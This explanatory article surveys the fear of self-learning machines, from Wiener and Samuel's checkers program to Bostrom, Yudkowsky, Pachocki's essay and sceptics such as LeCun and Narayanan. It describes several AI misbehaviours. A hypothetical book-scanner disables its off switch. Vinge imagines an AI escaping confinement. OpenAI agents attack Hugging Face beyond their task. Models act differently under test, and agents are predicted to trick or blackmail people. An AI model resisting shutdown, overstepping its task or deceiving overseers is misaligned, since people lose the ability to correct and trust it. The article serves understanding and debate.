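# The fear of machines that learn by themselves

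## What it means for a machine to learn by itself

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets better at a task by working through data or by practising, without a programmer writing the rules in advance. Spam filters, the programs that beat the best human Go players, and the language models behind today's chatbots all come from machine learning. Because the rules come from training, the people who build such a system may not know what those rules are. Some futurologists and AI researchers fear that machines that learn without human labels or correction could acquire goals nobody chose or reach conclusions nobody can follow. Others in the field think this fear is misplaced, and still others worry less about the machines' goals than about how little anyone can see of how they work.

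The loose use of "self-learning" makes the argument harder than it needs to be. In everyday use, the word covers any learning in which people do not supply the right answer for each case, a description that fits several techniques with little else in common. The word has a narrower meaning in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission's edition of *Recital 12* describes self-learning capabilities as "allowing the system to change while in use". Most systems that newspapers call self-learning do not change in this way.

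### Labels, and doing without them

People usually contrast self-learning with supervised learning, in which someone pairs each input with the correct output and the program learns to produce the output from the input. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding explanation of which software the AI Act covers, give the spam filter as an example. Developers train the filter on emails that humans have marked "spam" or "not spam", and it then sorts new emails by the patterns it learned. People choose the emails and the two categories, label each email, and decide when the filter makes few enough mistakes to stop training.

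In supervised learning, people label examples with the correct answers but do not decide how the program reaches those answers. In a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, layers of simple calculating units pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths are called weights. Training changes these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, describes how the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, though nobody coded any of this. Opacity, which means that people can see what a system does but not why, is therefore a problem in supervised learning too.

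Unsupervised learning is a way to look for structure in unlabeled data. "Unsupervised" means only that the data have no labels; people are still in charge. The European Commission gives the example of drug discovery, where companies group chemical compounds by similarity to find possible treatments. The best-known grouping algorithm, k-means, is simple enough to run by hand.

If we ask the algorithm to split the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 into two groups, it needs two starting centres, such as 1 and 2. It then repeatedly puts each number in the group of the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its group.

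In the first round, only the number 1 is closest to the centre at 1. The other five are assigned to the centre at 2, and their average is (2 + 3 + 10 + 11 + 12) / 5 = 7.6, so the centres are now 1 and 7.6. In the second round, 2 and 3 are closer to 1 than to 7.6, so they join the first group. The groups become 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12, and the centres move to 2 and 11. In the third round, no number changes group and the algorithm stops. The sum of the squared distances between the numbers and their centres falls from 89.2 after the first round to 4 after the second.

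The algorithm grouped 1, 2 and 3 without being told that they belong together, but people chose the six numbers, the measure of distance, the starting centres and the stopping rule, and asked for two groups. The algorithm's score could not have settled how many groups to use, because adding groups never makes the best possible score worse. Three groups would lower it to 2.5, and six groups, one for each number, would lower it to zero. The output also has no meaning until a person interprets it. If the numbers are ages, the groups might be toddlers and schoolchildren; if they are minutes of delay, the groups might be trains that ran nearly on time and trains that did not.

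### Predicting the next word

Self-supervised learning takes its answers from the data. The training program hides part of the data, the model predicts the hidden part from the rest, and the program compares the prediction with what it hid. The European Commission classes this as a kind of unsupervised learning. In *Self-supervised learning* (2021), Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra of Meta called the term "unsupervised learning" "ill-defined and misleading", on the grounds that self-supervised training uses far more feedback than standard supervised or reinforcement learning. Their objection seems right for language models, because the text itself supplies the correct answer for each word the model predicts.

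A language model learns by predicting the next word (or, more precisely, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next in the text. Suppose the text is "She put the kettle on the stove", and after "on the" the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.25. The loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Later in training, the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.5, and the loss has fallen to −ln 0.5, or about 0.69; at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

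Added up over a whole text, this yields the objective that *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) sets out for modern language models:

J(θ) = Σ log P(xₜ | x₀, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and xₜ for the word at position t. Training increases J, which is the same as decreasing the total loss.

Nobody marks the model's answers during this training, but people wrote the text, and other people chose which texts to use. They also chose the objective, which measures agreement with the text whether or not the text is true. Nobody lists in advance what the model will learn as it reduces its loss. LeCun and Misra gave the example of a sentence about one animal chasing another across the savanna, with both animals blanked out. To fill the gaps well, a model has to have learned that lions chase wildebeest there, and that cats chasing mice belong in a kitchen.

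### Learning by trial

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to a higher score more likely. The European Commission gives the example of a robot arm that learns to grasp objects. The arm's own attempts are the data, and training changes the weights of the network that selects its movements. Nobody demonstrates the right movement, but people write the scoring rule, build or choose the setting in which the arm practises, and end the training when the grip is good enough. A score can also arrive long after the action that led to it, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the subject as making decisions in sequence, with delayed consequences and limited information.

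The objective is the average score the system can expect. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes this for language models as E[r(o)], where r(o) is the reward for an output o. The formula does not include what the designers had in mind when they wrote r, so a system may score well in a way they did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Self-play goes further by training game programs without human examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program given no knowledge of the games except their rules. It began by playing random moves against itself, learned from the results, and within 24 hours played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March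 2016, had trained on records of human games. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on these programs, describes self-play methods as ones that "teach themselves which examples to learn from".

This comes close to the popular picture of a machine that learns alone, although people supplied the rules, the definition of a win and the computing time. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out that the method suits only problems where a contest between two agents produces the data the system needs. Go is such a problem because exact rules determine who wins, but no such rules exist for judging a letter of condolence.

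### How a current language model combines the techniques

The makers of a language model use nearly all of these methods, one after another. They first collect and filter text, which takes a good deal of human labour. The next stage is pretraining, which is self-supervised, and in it the model learns by making predictions about an immense quantity of material. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful.

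The next stage is supervised learning, in which developers train the base model on selected pairs of requests and good responses. According to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), this stage encourages the model to follow instructions. Two kinds of reinforcement learning come next, and they differ in where the score comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, most of which those people never see. Developers can also have another AI model compare the answers, which saves labour but risks passing on any biases that model has.

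The other sort uses questions with answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* gives the rule as r = V(o, a), where a checking program V compares the model's output o with the known answer a and returns a reward r. One common method has the model write several answers to the same question, then subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* explains. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.25. The right answer then counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The program checks the result and may not check the reasoning that led to it.

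Both kinds still depend on people to state preferences or provide reference answers, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* presents this as an obstacle to doing more such training. It proposes drawing the reward from ordinary internet text. The model predicts the next passage and is scored on how close its prediction is to the real one. Other researchers have tried using the model's own confidence as the reward. In such schemes, human judgement goes into designing the score rather than into individual answers, so a mistake in the design affects every answer.

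Throughout these later stages, developers alternate between training and testing, and they stop when the model meets their specification. They then build it into a larger system that includes filters and tools such as web search, and release it.

### Changed weights and stored memories

Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release. A lawyer writing in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, explains that, as a result, neither the documents users give a model to read nor the preferences they ask it to remember become part of the model. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), cost and complexity keep most developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) from updating weights continually.

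Many products nevertheless seem to remember, by keeping notes outside the model. In *Memento-Skills*, an agent looks up a skill relevant to its task in an external store, uses the frozen model to apply it, and then revises the store based on the result. *Learning on the Job* (The Memory Company, 2026) reports a test of a similar arrangement on two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, in which software turned each episode of work into plain-language rules. Agents with and without memory started at the same success rate, which then rose for those with memory as the store filled up and stayed flat for the others. The company has an evident interest in that result, but the mechanism is not in doubt, and the models' weights did not change.

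Notes in a memory store are easier to monitor and undo than changes to a model's weights. A person can read a note and delete it, which ends its direct influence on later tasks. A weight is one number among billions, with no text to explain it. Changing many weights at once can alter behaviour in places that nobody thought to check, and the reliable way to undo this is to restore an earlier copy of the model. Even with frozen weights, though, a model with six months of notes may act quite differently from the one its developers tested. The European Commission describes self-learning as a change in a system's behaviour during use, so that the same input may give a different result. This wording does not specify whether the change is in the weights or in the notes.

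The Memory Company calls its method continual learning. In the stricter sense, which matters more for the fear of machines that learn unwatched, continual learning means that the model's weights keep changing after release. The system then learns from whatever it meets in use. People can decide beforehand which experiences it may learn from, how large a change to allow and what should stop the learning, but they cannot examine a finished model before each change takes effect. The column in Mint observes that an evaluation before release would then show only what the model could do on the day of the test. Researchers have built experimental agents that update themselves in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe a more ordinary kind of update, in which developers fine-tune a model further after release. Because this happens in successive rounds, developers can test each version before users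 get it.

### What counts as a learned goal

The objective that people write into a training program is a rule for changing the model's weights. The trained system does not necessarily aim at that objective. A released language model with frozen weights has no loss to reduce, since nobody is computing one. Whether it aims at anything is a separate question, which people usually investigate by watching what it does.

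A learned goal here means an outcome that a trained system reliably steers towards across situations, whether or not anyone specified it. Having such a goal does not imply consciousness or desire. The European Commission's guidelines similarly allow for "implicit" objectives, which nobody stated but which can be deduced from a system's behaviour. These objectives may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. Recital 12 of the EU's AI Act adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

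A delivery robot might be trained with a reward for reaching the reception desk, in a building where the desk always stands beside the window. Going to the desk and going to the window earn the same score, so training does not favor either goal. Then someone moves the desk. If the robot still goes to the window from any starting point, and finds its way around chairs in its path, it has learned the goal of reaching the window, which nobody chose. If it turns in circles, it has only lost its skill. One odd action would not distinguish these cases, so the definition requires reliability across situations.

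The worry that a system will pursue goals nobody chose is distinct from the worry that it will reach conclusions nobody can follow. Everyone understood AlphaGo's goal, winning at Go, yet some of its moves greatly surprised expert commentators. Anyone who moves the desk, by contrast, can see the robot's mistake. People can look for a learned goal by changing the situation and watching what the system does. To follow a conclusion, they must trace how the system reached it, and Bengio and colleagues report that the inner workings of current models remain poorly understood. Both worries apply when a system behaves differently under test, which the same report describes as increasingly common. Watching the system is then a poor guide to its goals, and people cannot yet read the weights, which might reveal them.

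## Why some futurologists and researchers see a threat

The case for alarm predates most of the techniques it now concerns. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce nothing that people have not put into it. People who believed this often assumed that humans could step in at any time and change what a machine was doing. Wiener's counterexample to the belief was a program that played checkers (draughts).

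### The checkers program

Wiener credited the program to IBM and did not name its author, the engineer Arthur Samuel. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. The computer started with the rules, a sense of direction and a list of board features that might matter. The list did not specify how much each feature mattered or whether it helped or hurt.

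The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. The score was a sum of features, such as how freely the pieces could move, each multiplied by a weight. The program chose its move as if the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program. If one move could lead to positions worth 3 or −5, and another to positions worth 1 or 0, it made the second move, because the worst result was 0 rather than −5.

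Learning consisted of changing the weights. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve. After each move, it compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current one. Suppose it had scored the earlier position at 10 and the new figure was 16. The first score was then probably too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. A feature that kept showing the weakest connection with these corrections went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the program tried another in its place. (Wiener described the machine as stopping between games to study its record, which is close but not quite how Samuel's program worked.)

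For practice, the program played against itself. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights during each game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was on the wrong track. Over a first series of 28 games, the play went from extremely poor to better than average, although Samuel called the learning "quite erratic". Some fairly good amateurs who played against the program between the fifteenth and twenty-first games found it tricky but beatable.

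Samuel kept one weight fixed, the one for having more pieces than the opponent. This weight set the program's goal. With the sign reversed, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and practice would only have made it better at losing them. Fixing the weight also kept the program from passing its own test without learning anything about checkers. The program was learning to make its present score agree with its later one, and a score that simply counted the squares on the board would always have agreed, since that number never changes. Samuel saw this danger, which is closely related to reward hacking, and dealt with it in a footnote.

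### What Wiener concluded

Wiener wrote that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". His evidence was fairly modest. People who had played Samuel's checkers program had not foreseen its tactics and found even its choice of weights original, but Samuel had fixed its aim. He also knew which feature each weight belonged to, which nobody knows for the billions of weights in a language model. Wiener's more lasting point was that people may react too slowly to stop a machine before it does harm.

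Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually. But he worried that understanding it might take them longer than the machine needs to finish its task, so their criticism would come too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before he can brake. Learning makes the delay worse because the designer has not chosen the steps the machine takes. The designer and operator, he wrote, lose "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which it reaches its conclusions.

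Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off is not enough if the operator doesn't learn in time that he should. He compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have nothing wrong with his muscles or motor nerves but cannot stand up because he cannot sense what position his body is in. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner can stop production at any time, but he may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

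The factory does exactly what its owner asked for. Wiener argued that if people cannot intervene in time, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His most serious example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

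Neither of these dangers requires a machine to have a goal of its own. The factory owner chose the wrong goal and found out too late. Wiener went further in places, comparing intelligent machines to the educated Greek slaves of less intelligent Roman masters and arguing that no servant can be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. But this was an analogy, and he did not explain how a machine would come to have goals different from its owner's.

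Wiener was more cautious than people who quote him sometimes suggest. In an interview for U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), he said he did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever. He thought the danger was mainly "intellectual laziness", the temptation to leave decisions to the machine. He also said the checkers program had beaten its inventor, Samuel, only until Samuel learned a little more about checkers. Samuel published a reply disputing Wiener's conclusions.

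### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea that machines might take over the design of machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he thought the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He believed that people could then build one at the level of a human baby for many times the expense of the lizard, and one at the level of the baby Newton for only a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought science would then develop explosively, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

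Good had already observed in a note that machines trained by reinforcement were liable to make decisions whose logic their designers did not fully understand. He suggested that people would tend to call such decisions "judgements". He also thought a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

The best-known version of this idea comes from a 1965 article by the mathematician I. J. Good. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, credits that article with the basic argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an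 "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems that produce better AI systems, which are then better at producing the next ones.

The definition does not determine how quickly machines would improve. If the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the total time (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. If every generation takes two years, progress is steady, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down. Good's argument supports an explosion only if the machines' design ability grows faster than the difficulty of the design problems.

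Good (1965) was hopeful about the outcome and began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he added that ultraintelligent machines would design later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. This makes Wiener's problem harder, because people who could not follow one machine's reasoning would have to rely on it to design the next.

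Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *Technological Singularity* that Good had left out the most disturbing part, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also thought nobody would stop the development of such machines, because each advance in automation brings economic, military or artistic advantages, and a government that forbids one merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Developers could build strict rules into a machine, but Vinge expected any effective rules to make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

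Vinge also thought that keeping the machine locked up would not work. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could do ten years of planning in a little over five minutes of the captors' time. This is the difference in speed that Wiener described, but here the faster party is trying to escape. The example assumes that a way out exists and that more thinking would find it. Vinge acknowledged that speed has limits, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

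Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He accepted that it might never arrive, for instance if nobody managed to automate the design work needed for better hardware. Good had guessed 1978, which was wrong. Dates are the least reliable part of this literature, but the argument about what would happen after such an intelligence arrived does not depend on them.

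### Why an unchosen goal might be dangerous

The argument still lacked a good explanation of why very capable machines would act against people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered one in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could pursue almost any aim, including a trivial one. On this view, people cannot count on a machine to become kind as it becomes more intelligent. He then argued that very different aims call for many of the same means. Whatever its aim, a system will usually do better with more resources and fail if someone switches it off.

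Suppose a system's only aim is to scan as many as possible of 1,000 books, and there is a 10 per cent chance that staff will switch it off halfway through. If it leaves the off switch alone, it will scan an average of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 500 = 950 books. If it disables the switch, which takes as long as scanning ten books, it will scan 990. A system that chose its actions only by the average number of books scanned would disable the switch, even though its aim involves no fear of death or dislike of the staff.

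The same reasoning applies to money, electricity and computing power. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, therefore argued that a machine indifferent to people might use the scarce resources they need to survive for something else. It considered this more plausible than stories of resentful robots, which it dismissed as science fiction.

Resistance to being stopped would do most to turn a mistake into a catastrophe, but it requires a system that plans ahead, understands that it can be stopped, has some means of preventing this, and has an aim that outweighs everything else. If the scanner's aim gave enough weight to the staff's ability to stop it, 990 would no longer beat 950. Bostrom's argument describes what a capable planner with a certain kind of goal would have reason to do, but leaves open whether training produces such planners.

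In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers run the procedure that adjusts the weights but cannot interpret the result, so they have no dependable way to give the machine a chosen purpose. Wiener had told people to choose the purpose carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the system may not adopt even a well-chosen purpose.

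Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, and a taste for energy-rich food helped them do so. People inherited the taste but not the aim of leaving offspring, and they now make sweeteners that contain no energy. A system trained to please its users might likewise end up pursuing something that merely went along with pleasing them during training. The delivery robot that learned to go to the window instead of the reception desk is a small example. The analogy has a weakness, because developers can test a model, find behaviour they dislike and train it again, while nobody oversaw natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares think this testing and retraining will fail once a system is capable enough, and they call for an international halt to developing such systems.

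### A warning from inside a leading laboratory

Several of these arguments are harder to dismiss because a senior figure in the industry accepts them. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His September 2026 essay, *An Alien Mind*, describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of repeating a fairly simple optimisation step an enormous number of times (Pachocki, 2026). He calls large training runs experiments and says that their results sometimes surprise the people who run them and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

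Pachocki's most important admission is that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a system applies what it learned in training to situations that the training did not include. He writes that they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, developers can't calculate how a model will behave in a new situation the way an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a load that nobody has yet put on it. They have to test the model, and they can only test it in situations that someone has thought of.

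Pachocki distinguishes between getting a model to try to accomplish the task people set it and getting it to hold to broad principles, such as honesty, when its instructions are unclear or conflict. Developers want both, but he considers the principles more important in the long run. He finds a weakness in each of the two main ways developers teach these principles.

In one training method, a grader, usually another AI model, checks the model's actions against a written set of principles, and the actions that comply are rewarded. This works well in typical cases but depends on which situations the training covered. Pachocki cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a limit on manipulating people but took other actions that were outside the scope of their task and against the spirit of what they had learned in training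 for other situations.

The other method steers a model towards the well-behaved characters and reasoning in the human writing it learned from in pretraining. This can fail when developers then train the model hard on difficult objectives, because it may learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever conclusion achieves the objective. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents with another company's model. He also reports that OpenAI's main method of checking models, reading the reasoning they write out, is becoming less reliable.

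He expects progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, and he expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with people, tricking them or blackmailing them. He argues that an AI would not have to surpass people at everything to be very dangerous, only at enough things. He thinks no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

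The essay relies on Pachocki's testimony and offers little data. He says GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figures. OpenAI may also benefit when people believe its products are extraordinarily powerful. But a company has little to gain from saying that its methods of control are inadequate and that governments should coordinate to slow development where necessary. Pachocki's statements about what OpenAI cannot do therefore seem more credible than his forecasts, which nobody can yet check.

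He does not share Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. He wants slowdowns, shared safety requirements and outside auditors, along with continued research. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. He also says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. Vinge had predicted that competition would push people who understood the danger to pursue such work anyway.

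### The argument step by step

No single author states the case in exactly this form, but its strongest version runs roughly as follows.

1. Training rewards behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A trained system may therefore acquire a goal that nobody chose. (See "Do learning systems form goals nobody gave them?")
2. People cannot reliably tell which goal a system has learned, or follow how it reaches its conclusions. (See "Can people see what a trained system has learned?" and, for those who consider this the main danger whatever the system's goals, "The view that the danger is not being able to follow the machine".)
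3. AI systems will learn and act faster than people can check them, especially once they do much of the work of building their successors. (See "Can learning go on without people checking it?", which includes measurements of how much AI research AI already does.)
4. A capable system with almost any unchosen goal would have reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off. (See "Do learning systems form goals nobody gave them?" for experiments and "Why sceptics think the fear is misplaced" for objections.)
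5. Some systems will become capable enough that people could not stop them once they resisted. (See "Why sceptics think the fear is misplaced".)
6. Competition will lead developers to build and release such systems before anyone has solved these problems. (See "What the law requires to be disclosed, and how it treats systems that keep learning" for what legal duties might change.)

Conclusion: people could lose control, perhaps permanently, to systems that work towards ends nobody chose. (See "What the evidence supports".)

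The conclusion is about what could happen, so the premises need only be reasonably likely. But there are six of them, and small differences of opinion about each one compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together a chance of about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the combined chance is less than 2 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, but they help to explain how informed people can agree about much of the argument and disagree greatly about the danger. Rejecting one premise also does not remove every risk. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner even though he chose its goal himself, which makes the first premise false in that case.

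### Futurologists and others

A futurologist regularly forecasts long-term changes in technology and society. The role requires no qualification, and people apply the word to others more often than to themselves. Vinge fits it fairly well. Wiener also made predictions, but he was a mathematician, and he declined to guess when machines would play master chess because he was no expert on the game. Good was a statistician, Bostrom is a philosopher, Yudkowsky and Soares work on AI safety, and Pachocki directs research at a company that builds machines that learn by themselves. Calling the alarmed view a belief of futurologists therefore leaves out most of the people who developed it.

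Ray Kurzweil, the best-known living futurologist, expects things to go well. Pachocki credits him with foreseeing, at the end of the last century, that machine intelligence would begin to overtake human intelligence at about this time. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029 and a far greater transformation by 2045. He acknowledges serious dangers but expects people to extend their minds by merging with their machines, so that the new intelligence would still be largely human. Vinge considered a similar path in 1993 and hoped to find it clearly safer. He concluded that it deserved study but worried that it might create a "rather sinister elite" of people with enhanced minds.

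## Why sceptics think the fear is misplaced

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence, thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Some later sceptics see no reason why an intelligent machine should want power, and some expect progress to be slow enough for people to correct their mistakes. Others think the fear draws attention away from harm that AI companies are doing now.

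### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces an abridged version of the reply. A machine, Samuel wrote, "does not possess a will", and unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also wrote. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or consider the human will an illusion.

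The subsidiary intentions matter most here, and Samuel's own program illustrates them. He gave it the aim of having more pieces than its opponent. If it looks ahead and finds that it can give up one piece now and capture two on its next turn, it makes the sacrifice for a net gain of one piece. An onlooker would say it meant to set a trap. Samuel wrote no rule about traps, but the trap follows from the piece count and the look-ahead procedure, both of which he wrote.

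The intentions a machine derives from its programmer's rules can still surprise the programmer, since a person can know a set of rules without knowing everything that follows from them. Samuel himself reported that his program came to play better than he did. His refutation is about where a machine's intentions come from, whereas Wiener was asking whether people could foresee them in time. The subtitle of Wiener's article warned of "unforeseen strategies". Both men could be right, because in Wiener's war game the machine derives its policy from the scoring rules, as Samuel described, and following that policy still destroys the country.

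Modern training raises another problem for Samuel's argument. He wrote the rules from which his program's intentions derived, but the developers of a neural network write only the procedure that changes the weights. The delivery robot learned to go to the window. People supplied its score and its building, but none of them gave it that goal. Samuel could answer that they put the goal in by accident when they placed the desk at the window. That answer keeps his principle true, but it would fit any behaviour, including the behaviour Wiener feared. The principle then means only that whatever a machine does has a human cause. This helps in deciding who is to blame, but it doesn't show that anyone is in control.

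Sceptics still make Samuel's argument. In Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Experts Urge Calm Amid AI Panic* (2026), Vishal Misra, the school's vice dean of AI, says that AI agents have no "volition of their own" and pursue only what people trained them to pursue. He regards the Hugging Face attack as purely a case of lax security. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the agents in that attack were working towards a testing objective that people had set, but acted autonomously once they were outside their test environment. Misra therefore seems right that the objective came from people. His claim that agents pursue only what they were trained to pursue is harder to defend, because nobody understands the models well enough to be sure they have no other goals. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the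 AI company Anthropic, concedes that researchers understand just "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, Samuel (1981) reviewed a 1952 paper in which Wiener traced the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and denied that machines had an independent will. Samuel admitted that computers had since moved into work that Wiener thought beyond them, but he considered Wiener's conclusion still valid. He described Wiener's later fears as an "almost paranoid obsession" that blamed the computer for human failings. The description is unfair to much of what Wiener wrote. In the bottle factory example, the fault lies entirely with the owner, who sets the wrong target and notices too late.

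### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun (2019) argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in their ancestors. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals gain status and leave offspring. But intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them towards a goal, and it does not supply the goal. Animals got their goals, including survival, from natural selection. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason to expect them to have a survival instinct.

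Zador and LeCun pointed to other intelligent animals to argue that intelligence does not by itself create a drive for dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Since male and female elephants presumably do not differ much in intelligence, Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone.

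This is a good argument against the film version of the fear, in which a computer becomes clever and therefore wants to rule. It doesn't refute Bostrom's version, because he also holds that intelligence and goals are independent. The book-scanning system needs no instinct to disable its off switch; it does so because it will then scan more books. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point to LeCun in a 2019 online exchange, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

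LeCun answered that only a foolish designer would build such a robot, because the objective can include safeguards. In August 2025 he proposed building AI that can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within fixed limits that include submission to humans. A large enough penalty would make the scanner leave its switch alone, but the penalty covers only the switch, and the scanner might do just as well by persuading the staff to go home early. The designer has to describe everything that counts as interference, and training then has to produce a system that follows the description. LeCun wants to build the limits into a new kind of system, but today's language models get most of theirs from training. Zador and LeCun assume that such training works when they write of "whatever goals we set for it".

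There is also a problem with the claim about natural selection. Language models did not evolve, but they learn to predict text written by people, who did, and much of that text is about people trying to stay alive, win arguments and get their way. A model can learn these patterns without any instinct behind them. Experiments are needed to find out how often models act on the patterns (see "Do learning systems form goals nobody gave them?"), because the fact that models did not evolve does not settle the question.

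### Slow progress and ordinary controls

The fullest argument that the fear is misplaced is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal but took decades to do so and remained under human control. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it must test it, retrain staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for errors. Factory owners did not get the full benefit of electric motors until they had rearranged their factories around them.

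Slow adoption gives people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has done minor work well, so they should notice a badly mistaken goal while the system can do little damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that engineers have many ways to control a system besides perfecting its goals, such as limiting its access, monitoring it, and building in automatic cut-offs.

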